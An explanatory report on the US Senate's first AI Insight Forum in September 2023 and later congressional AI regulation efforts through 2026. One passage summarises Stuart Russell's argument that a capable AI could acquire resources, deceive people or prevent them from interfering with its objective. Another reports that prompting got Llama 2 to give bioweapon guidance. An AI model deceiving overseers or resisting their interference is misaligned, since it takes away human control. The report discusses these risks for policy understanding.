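# The US Senate's First AI Insight Forum, 13 September 2023

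## How the forum came about, who attended and how it was run

The first AI Insight Forum was a private meeting about artificial intelligence between members of the US Senate and 22 invited speakers. It took place on 13 September 2023 in the Kennedy Caucus Room on Capitol Hill. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, hosted it. His guests included Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates, the former head of Microsoft, along with a smaller group of labor leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Eight more forums followed before the end of the year, but this is the one people remember, partly because the guests were famous and partly because of what they and the senators told reporters. They described Musk's warning of a danger to civilization and a show of hands in favor of some government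 role, and members of both parties complained that the public could not watch.

### From ChatGPT to the forums

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022. Within a year businesses were rushing to use "generative" AI, which can also produce computer code, images and audio. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, that worry about the possible harms had grown with the excitement. Many lawmakers were also thinking about social media. Bills on children's safety and privacy online had stalled in both chambers. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was unwilling to let "the techies figure it out" a second time, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, a report Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) had published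 earlier that day.

On 6 June 2023, Schumer and three other senators wrote to the rest of the Senate to announce three briefings on AI for senators only, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI*. The other senators were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The first briefing took place on 13 June, and the last, which was classified, covered national security. The four senators became the Senate AI Working Group, which later hosted all nine forums.

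On 21 June Schumer announced the forums in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The transcript from CSIS (2023) has two parts, one on aims and one on procedure. The aims went under the name of the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation was to be the "North Star", and the four letters stood for conditions on it:

- **Security** meant keeping AI out of the hands of hostile states and criminals, and also protecting workers whose jobs it might take.
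- **Accountability** covered exploitative uses, such as tracking children or biased hiring, and credit and payment for the artists and inventors whose work the systems use.
- **Foundations** referred to democratic institutions, above all elections, which Schumer feared that fabricated footage could discredit as early as 2024.
- **Explainability** meant that a user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another.

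Schumer called the last of these perhaps the hardest, since even experts cannot always say why an algorithm produces what it does. He wanted companies to find a solution that would not force them to reveal their algorithms. On other matters he only asked questions, such as how much the government should spend and how to balance private and open systems. The framework was a statement of aims and did not come with a draft bill.

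The Senate majority leader heads the party with the most seats and largely decides which bills come to a vote, but committees do most of the drafting. Each committee covers a field such as commerce or the judiciary, takes evidence, amends bills and sends them to the full Senate. Committees usually take evidence at hearings, which are normally public. Witnesses make opening statements, and each senator then questions them for about five minutes.

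Schumer thought this was too slow and too scattered for AI. He argued that Congress had decades of experience with labor and health care but almost none with AI, and that experts were not even sure which questions lawmakers should ask. By the time hearings had led to a law, he said, AI "will have evolved into something new". In the policy roadmap it published in May 2024, after the nine forums, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group added that AI does not fall neatly under any one committee.

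Senate committees were already working on AI, and Schumer did not propose to replace them. A week before the forum, he told the Senate that they had held at least eight hearings on the subject, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*. Three more took place in the same week as the forum. He expected the committees to write any resulting bills, so the forums could at most inform and speed up a process that other senators controlled.

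The White House had meanwhile taken a quicker route than legislation, obtaining voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. It announced eight more signatories on 12 September, the day before the forum. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for the online publication Tech Policy Press, describes the commitments as ranging from telling users when AI has generated content to testing systems thoroughly before release. The chief executives of three of the new signatories, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, attended the forum the next day. The commitments were not legally binding, which Schumer saw as the argument for legislation. He told reporters after the morning session that some companies had taken voluntary steps, but not all of them would.

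### How the day ran

A schedule obtained by Axios (2023) described the forums as "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". According to VentureBeat, Schumer had said at an IBM event in July that the guests would talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen".

The morning went roughly in this order. Schumer opened with a speech asking for help from people who build AI systems and from skeptics inside and outside the industry. Each speaker then had three minutes on a topic of their choice, which for 22 speakers comes to 66 minutes, more than a third of the session. Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion, with Heinrich and Young also taking part.

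The other senators could submit written questions but could not speak, according to *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC News report. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the guests as sitting at a big round table "all by themselves" while the senators looked on. The organizers invited all 100 senators and kept out the press and the public, which Rounds said would prevent grandstanding for the cameras. Because of the forum's rules, one person who described the discussion to Jalonick and O'Brien afterwards would do so only anonymously.

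Reports differ on how long the forum lasted. Fortune (2023) wrote of a "three-hour closed-door meeting", while *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023), from Senator Todd Young's office, called it an all-day event. Both descriptions fit the timetable, because the three-hour figure covers only the morning, when the famous guests spoke. VentureBeat described the morning session as the first three hours of six, and the schedule that Axios saw also allowed at least six. The organizers planned for six hours, but the afternoon may have run shorter or longer.

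The four hosts spoke to the press during the lunch break between the two sessions. Some of the best-known guests had begun to leave before then. The afternoon session was for closer discussion of regulatory questions, including licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems.

### Who attended

The table groups the speakers by the role in which they attended. The names come from the appendix to the 2024 roadmap. The right-hand column lists nine other people from the same organizations.

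| Group | Speakers | Colleagues also in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Elon Musk (Tesla, X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Alex Karp (Palantir), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Patrik Gayer (Tesla), Nick Clegg (Meta), Kent Walker (Google), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Shyam Sankar (Palantir) |
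| Former technology chiefs | Bill Gates (once of Microsoft), Eric Schmidt (once of Google, now chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group) | Ylli Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project) |
| Labor | Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO, a federation of unions), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild) | |
| Civil rights | Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Janet Murguía (UnidosUS, a Latino organization) | Laura MacCleery (UnidosUS) |
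| Entertainment and aerospace industries | Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association), Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association) | Karyn Temple (Motion Picture Association) |
| Research and advocacy | Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley, and Mozilla), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology) | Aza Raskin (Center for Humane Technology) |

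Some people belong in two rows. Stiehm spoke for a union of screenwriters, who had their own reasons to care about AI that can write. Raji was the only academic researcher among the speakers.

Senator Martin Heinrich's office's *READ OUT* and NPR's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), carried by Michigan Public, both put the number of experts at 22, but the appendix has 31 names. The nine colleagues in the right-hand column probably account for the difference. Axios had reported the day before that some guests would leave at midday and that Schumer was asking them to have a high-ranking deputy present for the afternoon. Altman planned to stay for both sessions, and the appendix lists nobody else from OpenAI. This explanation fits the list well, but it remains an inference because the working group did not mark who spoke and who deputized.

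*Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023) gave another common figure, that 14 of the 22 speakers were chief executives. That number is right going by the titles in the appendix, but five of the 14 (Wiley, Murguía, Chowdhury, Rivkin and Fanning) ran nonprofits or trade associations. The other nine headed technology companies. The Daily Beast also counted Gates and Schmidt among the "big-name tech CEOs", though both had given up those jobs years earlier. With those two and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, 12 of the 22 speakers were current or former technology industry leaders. That is 55 percent, a little below Miller's estimate of around 60.

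Only estimates of senators' attendance are available. Schumer told reporters that more than 60 had come to the morning session, according to Axios (2023). Miller gives more than 65, or about two-thirds of the Senate. The two figures are compatible, but neither is a roll call, and senators came and went during the day. Attendance in the afternoon is harder to establish.

### The later forums and the surviving record

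Eight more forums followed the opening session in 2023. They covered innovation (24 October); the workforce, and "high impact" uses such as lending and health care (both 1 November); elections, and privacy and liability (both 8 November); transparency and copyright (29 November); and long-term risks, and national security (both 6 December). The working group counted more than 150 experts in total. Its appendix has 174 entries, including a handful of repeat guests.

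The first forum was longer and better attended than any later session. The second lasted three hours, and the fourth lasted two hours with 16 guests. Besides the hosts, only two senators came to any part of the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", and only five came to any part of the ninth. The mix of guests also changed from one forum to the next, so the first forum's guests were not representative of those senators heard over the whole series.

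No official transcript of the first forum has come to light, and the most reliable surviving records are prepared remarks. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* gives Schumer's whole speech, Axios had a copy of Zuckerberg's remarks, and IBM gave reporters a preview of Krishna's. These texts show what the speakers planned to say, which may differ from what they said. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, is a fuller collection for the second forum, but nothing comparable seems to exist for the first.

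Remarks to reporters are another source. Senate Democrats published a transcript of what Schumer said outside the room, and Musk, Pichai and several senators also spoke to the press that day. These remarks are reliable evidence of the speaker's own opinion, but less reliable on what others had said inside. Wiley, Harris and Raskin gave their accounts later in broadcasts and podcasts.

Most of what is known about the discussion comes from attendees who passed on their recollections or notes, some of them anonymously. These accounts are more reliable when they match a written source. For example, Krishna argued against licensing in his preview, and the anonymous attendee told Jalonick and O'Brien that Krishna also did so at the forum. The working group's own summary, which came eight months later, is one paragraph long and attributes no views to individual speakers.

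## Musk's warning of civilizational risk and the other views put to senators

Musk spoke off the cuff, so the best evidence of what he told the senators is the extensive notes taken by Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. She read some of them to Raw Story, a news site, on her way out. By her account, Musk warned of "civilization risk", a term she had not heard before. He also called AI "a double-edged sword" and said people had to nurture its good side and find ways to address the bad one. Teslarati, a site that follows Musk's companies, relays an NBC News report that Lummis wrote down the phrase "civilizational risk" because it struck her, and later showed it to two reporters. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) also reports the sword comparison, citing a person in the room. That may be independent confirmation, but the source was anonymous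 and could have been Lummis.

Outside the room, Musk told reporters that "the question is really one of civilizational risk", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk warns of ‘civilisational risk’ posed by AI at historic gathering*, which quotes NBC News. He contrasted this with a conflict between one group of people and another, and described AI as "potentially risky for all humans everywhere". He argued that the government had to be "proactive rather than reactive" because a failure would have severe consequences.

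Musk's warning of civilizational risk was about how many people AI could harm and how badly, and he said little in it about how likely that harm was. He told reporters there was "some chance above zero that AI will kill us all", then added, "I think it's low", according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*. Some reports included only the first remark. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, quoted it from CNN without the qualification, which makes Musk sound more alarmed than he was.

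There is a case for acting early even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Safety rules usually follow accidents: a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and a regulator changes the rules. That process fails if the accident destroys the society that would have learned from it. Musk seems to have made roughly this point inside the forum. Someone who was present told the journalist Cecilia Kang that he said, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." It is unclear whether by "someone" he meant an AI system acting on its own or people misusing one.

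Other remarks from the session point toward the first reading. Edgerton's source recalled Musk telling senators to worry less about self-driving cars and more about "deeper AI", and describing data centers visible from space with intelligence that is hard to comprehend. Musk probably meant systems far more capable than those of 2023. Edgerton took "deeper AI" to mean deep learning, the method of training large networks on data, but self-driving cars rely on that too. Musk also said he had raised the subject with senior officials in China. In Kang's account, he had told them that an exceptionally smart AI would end the Communist Party's control of the country. This is existential risk in the sense of losing control, applied to a particular government.

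### The pause letter and xAI

Six months before the forum, Musk had signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Nearly 34,000 people had signed it by December 2023, according to Miller. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Kang wrote that Musk had called for a moratorium "even as he has pushed forward with his own AI initiatives". None of the published accounts of the forum includes a reply from Musk on this point.

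The two positions are compatible because the letter asked every laboratory to stop together, and a person can want that while refusing to stop alone. But if every laboratory reasons this way, none will stop. The pause would also have helped xAI, a newcomer, by holding OpenAI at the level of GPT-4 while xAI caught up. Confino observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. This is a reason to give Musk's word less weight, but it does not affect whether the danger is real.

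Attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also spoke of existential risks. An earlier version of their report, published by Fortune, attributed this to one person who asked not to be named. No record of Schmidt's words survives, so it is impossible to tell how closely his view matched Musk's.

### Harms already occurring, and hopes for the technology

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, had studied algorithmic bias, in which automated systems treat some groups worse than others. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that she had tried to emphasize real-world harms that were already happening. Her concern differed from Musk's in who is harmed as well as when. Musk had defined his risk as one that does not set one group against another, whereas a biased system harms some people, often those with little say in how it works, and spares others. A senator who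 thought only about dangers to everyone could miss that kind of harm.

Raji also responded to Musk's warning by questioning the safety of self-driving cars and in particular his company Tesla's Autopilot, a person in the room told Kang. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. Musk did not respond, according to Kang. If Edgerton's source was right, Musk had told senators not to worry about self-driving cars.

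Senator Lummis told Raw Story that one present harm, algorithms reinforcing discrimination, was a new idea to her, and asked, "how could an algorithm do that?" The usual answer is that a system trained on past decisions, such as who got a loan, tends to repeat any prejudice that shaped them. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO raised a different present concern, saying after the forum that she wanted workers involved from the start of the process so that they would not have to "sit back and take it" (Grisales, 2023, *Top tech CEOs discuss future of AI on Capitol Hill*).

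Schumer told reporters that only government could guard against bias, job losses and "doomsday scenarios". A legislature can in principle deal with all of them, but each speaker at the forum had three minutes, and headlines focused on Musk's warning of civilizational risk.

Several speakers focused on AI's potential benefits. Gates talked about feeding the hungry, Sundar Pichai of Google about health and energy, and others about curing cancer and strengthening national defense. These accounts are recollections or brief summaries, with no explanation of how AI would achieve such benefits.

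No detailed account has come to light of what Sam Altman told senators about AI's dangers or benefits. Kang reports that he told reporters afterwards that "we all share the same incentives of getting this right". That is open to doubt, because companies may all want to avoid a catastrophe and still have reason to release products before their rivals do. No record was found of any remark on risks or benefits by Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most large AI systems run. Kang mentions only that Huang sat next to Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

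### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Meta published its chief executive's full speech, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023). In it, he named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. He argued that access to the best systems would increasingly decide who had opportunities, and that open-source models, which anyone may download and run, spread that access widely. Meta had released an open-source large language model, Llama 2, in July. He added that Meta were not "zealots" about openness and kept some of their work closed.

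He said the next leading open-source model was coming from Abu Dhabi, and he preferred that the world's technical standard come from American companies that could work with their own government. A developer, he argued, could safeguard a model by selecting the training data, hiring people to attack the model and report its weaknesses (red-teaming), training it further toward acceptable behavior, and asking cloud companies to add filters. He added that many engineers think open code makes ordinary software more secure because more people can find faults and share the repairs. He also said free access would help people and smaller businesses compete.

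The points about American standards and competition concern who gains from AI, so the case for safety has to rest on cloud companies' filters and the comparison with open-source software. A cloud company's filter protects only the version that runs on that company's computers. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he said the filters would cover the systems "most people will actually use", since a person planning harm can choose a different version. Lummis had also assumed that AI resembles software in this respect, telling Raw Story she would have thought open-source AI had "almost a natural audit function". But an engineer can find a mistake by reading a line of code, while a language model consists of billions of numbers. Russell (2023), a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the eighth forum, that the inner workings of such a model are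 largely impossible to understand. Even if a developer repairs a model, the copies people have already downloaded don't change.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, attacked the safeguards. They criticized Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, according to the notes to the group's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). Harris told the room that engineers had tested Llama 2 at his request and that, after some prompting, it had given them guidance on making a biological weapon. Two senators and another person familiar with the meeting later described the exchange, which became testy.

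Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information with a web search, according to *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* (Jain, 2024). Jain adds that the answer made attendees laugh and presents it as a clear win. This account deserves some caution because it appeared six months after the event and calls the forum a "hearing". The reply raises the question of how much help a model gives beyond what a determined person could already get. A model might add nothing, or it might gather scattered facts, correct a user's errors and answer follow-up questions. Finding out would take a test comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. There is no sign that either man brought such a test to the meeting.

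Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gates also warned that open-source AI could create security risks, attendees told Kang. This side had commercial interests too, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Microsoft, Gates's old company, had invested heavily in OpenAI. Zuckerberg left himself room to change course. If AI systems ever got "close to the level of superintelligence", meaning far beyond human ability, he said the balance of interests would shift and Meta would "reconsider this approach". He did not define "close" or suggest that anyone outside Meta should decide. Because a company cannot recall an open model, Meta would have to recognize the threshold before releasing the model that crossed it.

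### The eighth forum's question about doom

The senators returned to the subject of catastrophe on 6 December 2023, at a forum with 17 speakers and far fewer senators in the audience. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, recalled the pause letter and asked for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms". According to Miller, Schumer also asked everyone to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental task. P(doom) is a person's best guess at the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Attendees remembered this question best, but it is not in the written text. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

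Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, put the chance of disaster in the double digits. He saw little use in a more exact figure, since he thought any odds from a coin flip to Russian roulette were unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, declined to give a number and placed AGI among other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that weather forecasters predict something they cannot change, whereas people decide what AI gets built, so the chance of disaster depends on what they do.

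Russell also said that the people who answered zero matched "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in the matter, including people who work for AI companies or invest in them. Nobody has published the full set of answers, so outsiders cannot check this. Even if the match was as strong as Russell remembered, people may adopt beliefs that benefit them financially, or people who see no danger may be more willing to work and invest in AI. A financial interest does not always lead people to dismiss the risk, since Musk had one and still warned of civilizational risk in September. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected.

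Russell's written statement explained how people might lose control of AI. The surviving accounts of Musk's remarks include no such explanation. Engineers normally give a machine an objective, and if they specify it badly, the machine pursues the wrong thing. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A more capable system could also acquire resources, deceive people or prevent them from interfering, because doing so would help it reach its objective. Russell thought language models made the problem worse because they learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals, and nobody can tell which ones.

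Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, tried to connect this with the concerns Raji had raised in September. He told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger dangers, so work on present harms could also reduce later ones. That is true of some measures, such as independent testing, but an unbiased system can still escape human control.

### Open models and AI risk by late 2026

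In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg moved some way toward using his exception. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He did not name any model that Meta would hold back, and the letter may not reflect the company's position at the end of 2026.

By then the public was asking the question Schumer had asked in private. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off an online panic in September 2026 as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that there is still no scientific way to work out these odds, and that some people who quote them mean human extinction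 while others include lesser disasters. Altman told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

In 2023, Musk was among the most vocal executives about the danger of AI. By mid-September 2026, the technology industry's warnings had grown more urgent, and chief executives were calling for regulation. They met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described as "political intransigence in Washington".

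## The call for a federal regulator and what Congress did with it

At the forum, Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that "every single person raised their hands", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. But Musk told Fox Business and other reporters that Schumer had asked who favored AI regulation, and said he believed "almost everyone" had raised a hand.

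The discrepancy matters little, because the question named no agency, power or penalty. Someone could raise a hand whether they wanted government to license every large model or only to publish advice. Keeping a hand down in front of a room full of senators would also have been awkward. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters he had not heard much at the meeting about what the rules should be. He did not think senators were close to agreeing on an overall framework, according to The Washington Times (2023), and he hoped they would begin with baby steps.

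Schumer took the raised hands as a message that Congress had to try to act. He feared that companies outside the voluntary commitments would pull everyone else down to the lowest standard. A company that spends months testing a model can lose customers to one that does not, so even a careful company may want a law that binds its rivals. This helps explain why competitors agreed that government had a role, though they disagreed about what the law should require.

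### What the speakers wanted

Musk said it was "important for us to have a referee", as in a sports game, to make sure the players obey the rules. He thought the country would probably someday have an AI agency that "stands on its own", like the Federal Aviation Administration or the Federal Communications Commission. But he said Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate. He said a group would first gather insights, then someone would propose rules and industry would object, and eventually a consensus would become law or regulation.

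That is roughly how an existing agency makes rules, but a new one can't start until Congress creates it and gives it powers. Musk did not say which powers he had in mind. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. An AI regulator with similar authority could keep a model off the market, whereas a weaker one could only penalize a company after the model's release.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had been more specific at a public hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. He proposed that developers of sufficiently sophisticated models should have to register them, get a license to operate and run tests before release, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI, IBM urge U.S. senate to act on AI regulation* (2023). Several senators suggested a new agency, and Altman welcomed the idea. By the time of the forum, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also wanted one. So did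 Elizabeth Warren and the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham, who had written a bill for a new digital regulator.

IBM disagreed at both meetings. At the hearing, its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked for "precision regulation" of how people use AI tools instead of how companies develop them. At the forum, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing proposals that other companies favored. Under IBM's approach, rules apply where the harm would occur, so a tool that screens job applicants would face stricter rules than one that suggests recipes, even if both run on the same model.

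Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman, warned that the industry might capture a new AI agency, that is, shape the agency's rules to its own advantage. The risk is higher than usual in AI because the companies have much of the expertise an agency would need. Licensing, though meant to protect the public, may also protect companies that already have a license, because OpenAI can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a start-up can.

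Congress could also have relied on existing bodies. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, had released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has enforcement powers, and its chair, Lina Khan, had pledged to use existing law against abuses of AI. But two days before the forum, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz wrote to the commission with concerns about its plans to regulate AI for disinformation and bias. Schumer said whether to create an agency was "one of the biggest questions we have to answer".

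The most developed Senate proposal came from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. Jalonick and O'Brien wrote that it would require companies to get a license for high-risk AI systems, and that a new oversight authority could audit certain systems for harms before granting one. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an outside body to check the models, whereas Altman's version had companies test their own.

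### One model under each approach

Suppose a company has trained a new general-purpose model that answers questions and writes text and code, and a bank wants to use it to assess loan applications. The table shows what each approach would have meant for the developer, as far as the approach's supporters had described it by September 2023.

| Approach | What the developer must do before release | Who could stop the release |
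|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing plan | Register the model if it is sophisticated enough, hold a license and run tests | The licensing agency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Pass an audit and obtain a license, if the model counts as high-risk | The oversight authority |
| IBM's rules on uses | Nothing for the model itself; the bank's lending tool would face the strict rules | Nobody, though a regulator could act against the bank |
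| NIST's voluntary framework | Nothing binding | Nobody |
| Musk's referee | Not specified | Possibly the new agency |

The choice between the first two rows and the third depends on where the danger comes from. If the main worry is an unfair loan decision, IBM's approach works well because the bank is easy to find and lending law already applies to it. It works badly if the worry is someone using the model to help make a weapon, because that person will not report the use to a regulator. A check before release could catch this, but only with a test that reliably shows what the model can do. Licensing also needs a threshold for which models it covers, which would burden harmless products if set too low and could miss a dangerous model if set too high.

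### The 2024 roadmap

Senators left the forum with different views on how soon Congress could pass AI legislation. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought it could do so within a year, while Mike Rounds, one of the four hosts, warned that Congress was not ready, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators*. Schumer, also cautious, told Axios that the European Union had moved too fast on its AI law and was having to pull back. He wanted committees to work as they had on the CHIPS and Science Act, a bipartisan law on semiconductors and research, and to draw on the forums for technical information.

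In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap that recommended neither a new regulator nor licensing. Its firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year in funding for non-defense AI research and development. It encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet "industry standards", but it left those standards to industry and attached no penalty to ignoring them.

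The senators had heard several ideas for deciding which systems deserve closer oversight. One was to go by technical size, such as the amount of computation used in training, and another was to go by use, as IBM wanted. They asked committees to consider a third, based on capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Computation is easy to count, but a developer with a more efficient training method can build a dangerous model below the limit. Capabilities are closer to what people fear but much harder to measure. The senators acknowledged this in the roadmap by suggesting "proxy metrics" for cases where tests fall short, so a regime based on capabilities might still end up counting computation.

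The senators also asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring tests before release. Altman and Krishna had disagreed on this question, and the working group did not answer it. The group also left the question of open-source models to committees, which were to study the effects of different release choices.

The roadmap was firmer on existing law. The working group wanted consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply consistently to AI, and wanted regulators to have the information they need to enforce them. It said an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. In the example, that could affect the bank, but the developer would have no new obligations before release.

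### What became law

In *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, Jalonick (2024) reported that the four senators were giving their recommendations to the committees, which would see what was possible. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee voted on three election bills. One would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, another would have required disclaimers on political ads made with AI, and the third would have created voluntary guidelines for state election offices. Schumer ranked them among the Senate's highest priorities for the year. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

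The clearest success is a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on this problem, but that does not show that the forums led to the act. The act regulates one harmful use and does not require developers to test or license their models.

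Congress also had to decide whether states could regulate in the meantime. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A later draft bill, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year ban that covered only state laws on developing AI models. When a federal rule displaces state rules on the same subject, lawyers call it preemption. Companies prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if the federal rule is weak, preemption can leave the public with less protection than before.

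### Congress returns to the question in 2026

The next serious attempt at a national system came from the House. On 23 July 2026 two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, proposed the FRONTIER Act with support from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties grew with the size of the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains the lower tiers:

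- A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- With $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, it would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also addressed Marcus's worry about capture with a yearly report to Congress on whether the private organizations that verify compliance were independent of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

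In September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman and Musk both supported the call. According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certifying new models and creating a federal agency, similar to what Altman had welcomed in 2023.

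The bill with the best chance of passing that year was a draft by Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Negotiators were debating whether to impose a duty of care, which would make companies show that they had taken reasonable precautions against harm, according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

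A duty of care can adapt as technology changes, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate that government, not the companies, should set binding standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go beyond those standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

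Congressional leaders did not all share the urgency. Thune was helping to write a bill, but Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking leaders for a vote on an AI bill. By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October Cantwell, who had expected a law by late 2024, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

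Knowing that a company supported regulation still gave senators little idea of what rules it would accept. That same month Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had objected in September that the Senate talks risked self-policing, and a month later its critics made a similar complaint about its draft.

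### The three bills of December 2026

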